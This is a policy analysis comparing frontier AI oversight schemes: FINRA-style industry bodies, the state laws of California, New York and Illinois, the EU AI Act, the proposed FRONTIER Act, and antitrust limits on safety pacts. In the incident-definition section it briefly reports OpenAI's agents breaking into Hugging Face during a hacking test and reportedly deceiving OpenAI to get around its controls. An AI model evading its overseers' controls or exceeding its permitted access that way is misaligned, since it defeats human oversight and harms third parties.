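In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court limited even FINRA's power to expel firms, ruling that it probably can't do so before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body would otherwise exercise government power without government control. If Congress wanted an AI standards body to be able to shut a developer out of the market, it would probably have to have a public agency oversee that body.

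### What the AI body would share with FINRA

As reported so far, the Standards Authority would be industry-based and write rules, as FINRA does, but it would have few of the features that make FINRA's rules enforceable.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokerages that serve the public | Voluntary; three companies are planning it |
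| Rules | FINRA writes them, and the SEC must approve the important ones | It would write standards, with no agency to approve them |
| Examinations | FINRA's own staff inspect firms and can demand records | It would certify outside auditors; no reported inspectors of its own |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | The companies have not announced any |
| Government supervision | The SEC oversees FINRA and hears appeals from its decisions | None |

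The companies could add some of the missing features by contract. Each member could agree in advance to pay a fine if it broke a standard, or to let the body publish a finding against it. Courts enforce such agreements between businesses. But a company that expected a heavy fine could resign first, unless the contract also made leaving slow and expensive. A company that never joined would owe nothing.

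Customers could make membership almost compulsory without a new law. If large corporate customers, insurers and government departments refused to use models from companies without the body's approval, a developer would lose a lot of business by leaving. The body would then need to check companies properly before approving them, because a customer who relied on a superficial check would be worse off than one who had made their own inquiries.

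An AI body would also differ from FINRA, which oversees brokers, in ways that legal power would not change. FINRA checks whether firms keep their clients' money separate, charge fair prices and give suitable advice, which are duties people have understood for decades. An AI body would have to write rules about dangers that its own experts are still learning to measure. FINRA also has so many members that losing one hardly matters to the others, while an AI body might have five or six important members. If it expelled one of its three founders, it would lose a large share of its income and of the industry it was supposed to cover.

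An essay from the Cato Institute (2026) suggests that independent technical organisations write and regularly update standards for evaluating models, and that accredited evaluators test frontier models against them before release. The standards would apply to particular concerns such as cybersecurity and wouldn't have to cover every model. Because the companies wouldn't write their own tests, this would remove part of the conflict of interest, but someone would still have to make them submit to testing.

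### The charge of self-policing

Musk, himself a signatory, made fun of the arrangement, saying the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord may be weaker than that, since each company mostly grades its own work with the help of an auditor it has hired. The description fits the Standards Authority better, because competitors there would write each other's tests. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics.

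FINRA's history gives the critics some support. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found in 1994 that for many popular stocks the dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, finding that the dealers had gained undue influence over it and that it had failed to follow up signs of misconduct. The NASD had to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and give people from outside the industry more say.

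The SEC could impose those changes because it supervised the NASD. If its members came to control the Standards Authority in the same way, no public agency could correct it.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with even fewer safeguards. After a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In its early years the code had no outside checks and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies that hadn't joined. The AI accord does require an outside auditor, but like the early code it has no penalties, so a company could get good publicity from signing without changing much.

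Supporters of an industry body reply that government is too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) concedes that the Examiner once published an attack on self-regulatory organisations as unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong to government. The article now argues that a FINRA-style body may be right for AI, because frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. Federal agencies often need more than a year to make a rule, and by then the rule may describe models that nobody uses.

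This is a good argument for letting specialists write the technical details but a weaker one for doing without supervision. Supervision does cause delays, however. If an AI body had to wait 240 days for approval, as FINRA sometimes does, the length of task that models can complete would more than quadruple in that time at the pace METR measured in November. To avoid such delays, a supervising agency could let urgent test standards take effect at once and review them afterwards, as the SEC does with some of FINRA's rules.

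The other reply is that an industry body could recruit experts more easily than the government could. Most of the people who understand how frontier models go wrong work at the companies that build them, and the government would struggle to hire enough of them at public salaries. An industry body could pay more and borrow engineers from its members. But the agency overseeing it would need some experts of its own, or it would have to approve whatever the industry proposed.

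American nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent than the chemical industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and grade them. Plant managers took the grades seriously, partly because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Safety improved markedly over the next two decades. AI companies might feel a similar shared interest, since a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all.

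This precedent is weaker support for a voluntary AI scheme for two reasons. A government regulator with the power to close plants backed the institute throughout. Most electricity companies at the time were also regional monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. AI companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, and a strict standard would cost some of them more than others, so they would have an incentive to bargain over it that the electricity companies mostly lacked.

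On this evidence, the critics are right that self-policing usually needs a public authority behind it, but an industry body can still be useful. In the examples that worked best, industry specialists did the daily work and a government agency could step in. Hassabis originally proposed a similar arrangement, which the three companies have since dropped, at least for now.

### Who would have a vote

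The companies have not said who would govern the Standards Authority. Its working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but the choice of a board matters more, because the board would presumably approve the standards.

If each of the three founding companies had one vote and a majority decided, any two could impose a test that favoured their own models over the third's. If decisions had to be unanimous, the standards would be only as strict as the most reluctant company would accept. Votes in proportion to fees would favour the largest company. Joint decisions by competitors about how to release their products also raise antitrust problems under any voting rule.

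FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members. They also reserve some of the industry seats by firm size, with small firms electing three members, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. Small brokerages still complain about FINRA, but they have representatives on its board when it writes rules that would cost them money.

An AI body could copy this fairly easily, with seats for academics, evaluators, customers and smaller developers, but it would have to decide which smaller developers qualified. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023, admitted only organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, by its own definition (Futurum Group, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*). Under a similar rule, a start-up would have no vote on the standards until its models were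 powerful enough for the standards to apply to it.

That might be tolerable if the standards applied only to frontier companies, but technical standards tend to spread. A hospital or bank that sees a respected test for the largest models may start to require it from every supplier, including companies that could not have afforded to help write it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, have more specific reasons to want a seat. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, add a filter after an incident, or switch the model off, but a company that has published the weights can do none of this for the copies that other people run. The first layer of the White House accord calls for monitoring during deployment, which is routine for companies that host their own models but nearly impossible for open-weight developers.

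A standards body could ask for stricter tests before anyone publishes a model's weights, because published weights can't be recalled. It could also, perhaps unintentionally, write rules that only closed models can satisfy. Google and OpenAI have released some open-weight models, but all three founders keep the weights of their leading models private. Meta and Nvidia, which have published many open-weight models, signed the accord but were not among the companies reported to be planning the Standards Authority.

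## What existing laws and proposed bills would require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois's requires independent audits, starting in 2028. California and New York require large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but do not require them to use any. The European Union expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with some exceptions, and its officials can order a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationwide and let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

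### The five schemes compared

All five schemes use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The American schemes set it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the European one at 10²⁵.

| Scheme and starting date | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Independent audit | Who may act | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
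| California, SB 53: 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents | No | State attorney general, who can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No | State attorney general, who can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
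| Illinois, SB 315: 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same as California | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Yes, every year | State attorney general, who can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice: 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessments and incidents, mostly to officials | Not of the company; the code calls for outside tests of the model, with exceptions | European Commission, which can fine a company and restrict or recall a model | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
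| FRONTIER Act (proposed): most duties a year after enactment | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | A safety framework, a report with each new model, incidents, and redacted audit reports | Yes, every year for large developers, plus continuing assessment for the largest | Commerce secretary, who can suspend a model; federal and state attorneys general, who can sue | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

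The maximum penalties differ widely. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The European maximum for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a large developer that refused to hire an auditor for a year could owe up to $365 million.

The American schemes also define a large developer differently. Illinois considers only revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is large if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on training and earned $100 million over that period would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company that had not yet sold anything would need neither, however capable its models were.

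### Why the state laws look alike

The three state laws are very similar in scope and substance except for Illinois's audit requirement, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In each state, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because outsiders can't test those models.

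OpenAI has endorsed this common template as the basis of a de facto national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company calls the approach "reverse federalism". States copy one another, without waiting for Congress, until companies face roughly the same rule everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), however, describes the Illinois law as an addition to an emerging patchwork. The patchwork is mild for frontier developers so far, since one framework and one set of model reports should satisfy most of the three states' requirements.

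New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. None of the three states' frontier AI laws now lets an official block a release.

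The states have also copied a narrow definition of a serious incident. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as in California's law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company might not have had to report it under that provision. A state could instead argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, which the definition also covers. But the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill at the time, and lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to elicit deception.

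This weakens the case for starting with disclosure. Ziosi and co-authors, who defend California's approach, also say the state must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If a company doesn't have to report one of the most informative failures of the year, lawmakers will learn of such failures only when a company or a victim chooses to publish.

### What an Illinois audit will cover

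Illinois keeps the disclosure rules and adds an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York law has an equivalent requirement.

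The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. It can see whatever material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in part. The developer may require the auditor to read that material on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

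The auditor then writes a report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but lets each company decide how strict to be on each subject.

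The law specifies when a developer must start hiring auditors but sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later. It also doesn't require an audit before a model is released, so a company that brings out a new model every two months could release six between one annual audit and the next.

State officials will see less than the auditor does, because the developer sends them the redacted report and the law lets it keep the redactions even if they ask for access. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report, which makes this look like a serious weakness. When deciding whether to sue, the attorney general may have to rely on a report that the possible defendant has redacted.

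Other states are working on rules for AI auditors but don't yet require frontier developers to hire them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a way of licensing auditors, and legislators there could consider a bill in early 2027. If these efforts work, Illinois developers will have more competent auditors to choose from by the time they need one.

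### Outside testing under the European code

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find. That describes the act's basic duties fairly well. A company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

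The code of practice goes further on outside scrutiny. A company can sign it to show how it will meet the act's requirements. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, and to have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few evaluators exist.

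The European evaluations test a model, so an evaluator might discover that a safeguard fails but not that managers ignored an earlier warning about it. An Illinois auditor could find the ignored warning without testing the safeguard.

Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the act in some other way. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers cover only the European market, so they may never apply to a model that an American company uses solely for its own research in California.

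### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act combines an Illinois-style audit with a federal power to suspend models. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six House sponsors, three from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The two had earlier released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, and the new bill turns one part of it into full legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

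The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't pass its audit by promising very little.

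The bill adds a second, more thorough check for very large developers, defined as companies that over three years earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to continuously assess whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. The organisation could ask for unredacted records, interviews and access to systems, and its work would cover models that the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not soften it first.

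#### A test of benefits against risks

The assessor would have to judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if it involves certain dangers such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping control.

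Under this standard, a very useful model may justify some risk, but weighing the two is difficult for the assessor. A team that is good at breaking safeguards may have no particular skill in estimating how many lives a model will save through medical research. The result also depends on which benefits the assessor counts. If a company predicts that its model will cure several major diseases, almost any plausible risk might look small by comparison, and an assessor would struggle to show that the prediction is wrong.

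#### Licences and lawsuits

The bill gives assessors a reason to be strict and to put their doubts in writing. An applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and methods, and the under secretary would have to find them adequate. If a model that the assessor had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, the assessor would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to make. The threat of losing a licence would help limit evaluator shopping, although the developer would still choose among the licensed assessors.

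Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed assessors, because the bill would protect them from nearly all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue an assessor only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. They could still sue the developer. This protection for assessors is considerably broader than the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

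#### The power to suspend a model

Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Auditors and assessors could not stop a release themselves, but an assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". In ordinary speech, the term means that a disaster may be about to happen. Read literally, however, the definition requires only that the risk be present, and a model with weak safeguards might pose such a risk for years without causing any harm. A company would argue for the ordinary meaning and a cautious secretary for the literal one, and the courts would probably have to decide.

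The secretary's first order would be provisional and could last no more than 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

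Federal officials, including the president, could also restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. Under the voluntary White House accord, an administration that thought a model dangerous would have to rely on informal pressure. Requiring an order with published reasons and judicial review would protect companies by making favouritism harder.

The bill is less clear about faults that are serious but not imminent. If an assessor recommends a repair, the company must say within fourteen days what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The penalties cover a company that blocks access, fails to respond or lies, but they don't expressly cover one that truthfully says it won't make the repair. The under secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation, since the rules must address "circumstances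 mandating corrective action".

Another limit is that the under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations may one day be as dangerous as models above the threshold are now. Congress would then have to change the law to cover it.

#### The effect on state laws

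The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A state might still argue that its obligations are not "new" because they were already in place when Congress acted.

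States would lose the power to write the rules for developers, but they could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, decide what their own agencies buy and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A single national rule would be simpler, and this one is stricter than what California and New York have now. But as drafted, the restriction on states would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If courts applied the restriction to existing state laws, California's framework requirement could lapse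 many months before the federal one began.

Illinois's law avoids duplication in a less disruptive way. A developer can comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as at least roughly equivalent, provided that the federal law also requires independent audits. Congress could let federal law replace state rules on the same terms, so that each state rule would stay in force until its replacement was working.

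#### Support and present status

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it supported parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, spoke in favour of the audits. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI also accepts the emergency orders.

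After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and hoped that a committee would take up the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, however, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to say when it would vote and suggested that the vote might not come until 2027 (Mark 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Committee approval would be only an early step. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

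The delay matters because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and start over in committee.

### Who could block a release under the June frameworks

Before the FRONTIER Act existed, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about blocking releases. Both companies' June 2026 frameworks give outside evaluators a role but don't let them block a release. Under Anthropic's framework, however, the government can act on what the evaluator finds.

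There are good reasons not to give a private evaluator a veto over a model's release. Nobody elected it, its tests may be wrong, and a mistaken veto could cost a company billions of dollars. These are arguments for giving the veto to a public official who must explain a decision and defend it in court, not for having no veto at all. If no official can block a release, a company can release a model even after an evaluator has reported a dangerous fault, and the public has to rely on the risk of embarrassment to deter it.

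Amodei argued in the essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework that AI should have a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. It can also ground a type already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Amodei wants government to have the same powers to block or reverse the release of a dangerous AI model.

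Under this proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for the four risks that Anthropic's framework covers. The government could "block or deter" deployment if the tests showed that any of these risks was unacceptable. It couldn't use this power for anything else, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to guard their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

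Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so any effective decision about an open-weight model has to come before its release. The FAA, by contrast, can ground every plane of a type already in service because it knows where they are.

A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise private evaluators and inspect their work. Amodei calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach. Officials would decide what evaluators must achieve, and evaluators would compete to find better ways to achieve it. The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed assessors is close to this idea. Competition could produce better tests than a slow-moving agency would, but it could also reward evaluators for pleasing their clients. The outcome would depend largely on how closely the government inspected the evaluators.

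The 737 MAX also shows the risk of delegating safety checks. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and it approved the plane without recognising the danger of a flight-control system that then contributed to both crashes. Licensed AI evaluators would at least work for organisations separate from the AI companies. But an agency that relies on other people's tests needs enough experts to notice when the tests are bad, and few AI experts are available.

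An older Senate bill follows the aviation model more closely than Amodei does. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's weapons laboratories could test for some dangers that private evaluators can't easily study, but a single government programme could delay releases if many developers finished models at once.

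### What the November principles add

In November Amodei published what he called an early outline of legislation, with five principles. Two are a speed limit on self-improving AI and a slower pace at the frontier. The other three concern outside scrutiny, and one of them changes the June position considerably.

Risk assessment is the most familiar principle. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long wanted risk assessments to be required for commercially released models, and the state laws already require large developers to describe and assess catastrophic risks. A federal version would extend the requirement to companies not covered by any state law, but would otherwise match what the leading companies already do.

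Testing and auditing also continues the June plan, which already called for compulsory tests by a qualified third party. The main addition is the principle of embedded evaluators, who could follow a model through training even if the company never intended to sell it.

The change follows from Amodei's argument in September that much of the danger may arise before anyone plans a release. If he is right, a power to block deployment would come too late unless it also covered internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.

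Anthropic can end its present arrangement with embedded evaluators whenever it likes. A law could also fix this weakness by giving evaluators a right of access that a company couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome report. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this for very large developers, since its assessors would work continuously and could request access to any records and systems they reasonably needed. But it doesn't require companies to let assessors work in their offices, and assessors who have to request each record may miss what an embedded evaluator would overhear.

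### What happens when an auditor finds a serious fault

Suppose in March 2028 a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue finishes a new model. An outside auditor finds that a moderately skilled person can get past the safeguards against biological weapons in an afternoon. In its safety framework, the company promises not to release such a model until the safeguards hold, but a rival has just launched a product, and the executives want to release the new model next week.

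In **California** and **New York**, the auditor would be involved only if the company had chosen to hire one. Ignoring the auditor's advice would not itself be illegal, but releasing the model would violate the company's own framework, and the attorney general could sue for a penalty. The company would have to summarise the risk assessment in the report published with the model, so it would either reveal the problem or risk a second violation by hiding it. Neither state could use its frontier AI law to stop the release. A company with a vaguer framework might not break the law by releasing the model.

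**Illinois** would require the company to have an auditor by then, but the auditor would check compliance only once a year. If the audit were under way, the auditor would record the broken promise, and the company would have to publish a redacted report within thirty days of receiving it. The model could have been on sale for weeks by that point. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, which would do little to deter a company that expected to earn far more than that in the same hour.

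In the **European Union**, a company that had signed the code would have promised to release the model only if it judged the risks acceptable, and would have to describe the outside tests in its report to the AI Office. If it released the model anyway, the Commission could restrict the model or order a recall, and fine the company up to $600 million. The company could avoid this by releasing the model everywhere except Europe.

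Under the **FRONTIER Act**, if Congress had passed it in time, a company of this size would have a licensed assessor. Events could then go as follows:

1. The assessor decides that the fault poses an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order suspending the release. Normally the company first gets a chance to respond and repair the fault, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
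3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has thirty days from that request to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40.
4. The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, which leaves the secretary five days to issue a final order.
5. The final order lasts up to 90 days. The company can challenge it in court, or repair the safeguards and ask the secretary to lift it.

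Releasing the model despite the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and the executives responsible could face prison. The order could also cover the model's use inside the company, which the European powers do not.

Anthropic's framework would probably lead to a similar result, because biological weapons are among the four risks it covers and the government could block the release if it found the risk unacceptable. Under OpenAI's framework, the auditor could report the fault but couldn't block the release. Under the voluntary White House accord, the auditor would report to a committee of the company's own board.

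The schemes differ more when the fault is less obvious, such as when the auditor can't break the safeguards but thinks the company's tests were too weak to show that they work. METR's August review of Anthropic ended in this sort of doubt. Under the state laws, the company would comply if it had run the tests its framework described. The FRONTIER Act's assessor could recommend better tests, but the secretary would have trouble calling the danger imminent. Anthropic's standard of "unacceptable" risk would let the government step in earlier, and officials would have to decide how much doubt justifies keeping a finished model off the market.

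## The request for an exemption from antitrust law

Congress may not vote on the FRONTIER Act before 2027. Until such a law passes, companies that want the whole industry to be more careful have to agree on precautions among themselves, and American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An exemption would allow agreements that the law might otherwise forbid.

Suppose three leading companies agree to each release one major model a year instead of two. They say safety researchers need the time, and they may mean it. But each company also saves the cost of training a second model and can keep selling the old one without worrying that the others will overtake it. Customers get fewer models and probably pay more for them. The agreement could have the same wording whether it was made to prevent a catastrophe or to protect profits.

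### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by showing that the agreements had benefits. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreeing to limit output is another.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The challenger can then try to show that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

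Safety is a difficult defence under either approach. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The argument for slowing AI is uncomfortably similar. Amodei wrote in September that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can worsen the risks of AI.

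Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled on this. A company that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

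Courts are much friendlier to technical standards. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, counts some 600 private standards bodies in the United States. He writes that courts were once very suspicious of private safety standards. In a 1961 case, a maker of gas heaters complained that a trade association had refused its product a seal of approval and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed without proof of harm to the wider market.

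Today courts apply the rule of reason to a standard unless it is a cover for a cartel. Hovenkamp's main example is *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators lost its suit against a sanitation body that had rejected its design. To win, the manufacturer would have had to show that the body discriminated against it or that the scheme as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

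Using a standards body against a competitor can lead to antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring organised votes against plastic pipe in a fire-safety association, regardless of its merits. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after members linked to one manufacturer used the society's name to discredit a rival's boiler safety device. An AI company that helped write a test in order to keep a rival's model off the market would take a similar risk.

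### Four kinds of safety agreement

Agreements about AI safety range from ordinary technical cooperation to something that looks very much like a cartel:

| Agreement | How an American court would probably treat it | What would make it riskier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Exchanging prices, release dates or product plans as well |
| Adopting a common test | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Designing the test to exclude a rival, or agreeing not to do better than it requires |
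| Refusing to release models that fail the test | Probably the rule of reason if each company holds back only its own failing models | Making one company's failure stop its rivals' work too |
| Slowing development together | A serious risk of being illegal per se | Applying the limit whatever the safety tests show |

Companies that tell each other how a model escaped from a test environment aren't limiting anything they sell, but they may still be more cautious about working together than they need to be. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they used only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. If so, that fear is discouraging tests of unreleased models, which are more useful because a company can still hold those models back.

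A common safety test is an ordinary standard as long as companies remain free to exceed it. AI companies could break antitrust law by agreeing that none of them would spend longer on safety testing than the standard required. Carmakers have faced similar accusations. In 1969 the US government accused American manufacturers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. They settled the case, which Hovenkamp cites. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

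Refusing to release failing models is the hardest of the four to place. Hovenkamp writes that members of a standards body may agree among themselves not to deploy a product that it has identified as unsafe. Felstead is more cautious, but he is considering a stronger scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It would work as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
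2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the other developers.
3. The other developers stop working on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step is the main legal problem. If only the company with the failing model has to stop, its competitors can keep selling and it has a strong incentive to fix the fault quickly. If all the companies have to stop, customers also lose the products of companies whose own models may not have failed.

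Felstead compares three ways of running such a scheme. If each company decides for itself to pause, the legal risk is small, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still cuts another's output. A formal agreement between the companies is the riskiest. It has the features that would make a pause work, such as a duty to notify the others, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

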